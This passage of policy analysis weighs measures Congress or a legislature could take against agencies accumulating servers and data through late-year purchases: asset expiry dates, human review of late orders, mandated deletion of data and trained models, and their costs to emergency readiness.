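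An expiry date on the assets would go further. Congress could require that any servers bought in the last month of a fiscal year pass to another body after three years unless it votes to let the agency keep using them. Like the 1990 law on expired accounts, this would work even if nobody noticed a purchase. But the servers in the example would still have two years of useful life and $16 million of book value, and moving them would waste some of that. An agency that expected to lose its servers might also stop maintaining them in the third year. And if Congress deadlocked, a service that most members wanted to keep could close.

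Human approval of late orders is the simplest of these measures to adopt and the easiest to turn into a formality. Reviewing the 4,000 small orders for half an hour each would take 2,000 hours, or about a dozen people working full time through September. Approving them in batches would be quicker but repeat the weakness of the contract reviews at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where officials relied on a faulty summary. It would be better to give officials the combined total for each type of asset, the expected running costs and a random sample of full orders. Some genuine purchases would miss the deadline, and the agency could move others to August.

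A legislature could require an agency and its suppliers to destroy every copy of a programme's data and models when the programme ended and to sign a statement that they had done so, with penalties if a copy turned up later. The requirement would need to cover models trained on the data, since they may retain some of it. No one can prove that a secret copy does not exist, so the requirement works best alongside limits on who can copy the data. Deletion would also destroy evidence that auditors might need and records that the public has a right to keep. A sealed copy at the National Archives would avoid most of that loss, as long as the agency could not reopen it on its own.

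All of these measures except carry-over could leave the government less prepared for an emergency. A public health agency that had deleted its infection data, or passed its servers to another body after three years, might need them again in the fourth. It could not count on renting replacement servers quickly, since suppliers in 2026 had sold their capacity far in advance. If the agency kept idle servers as insurance, its opponents could accuse it of hoarding, and they might also be right. One compromise is to leave emergency equipment with a separate custodian, list it in the register and let the legislature decide each year how much to keep. The government would then pay every year to store and test machines that might never run.
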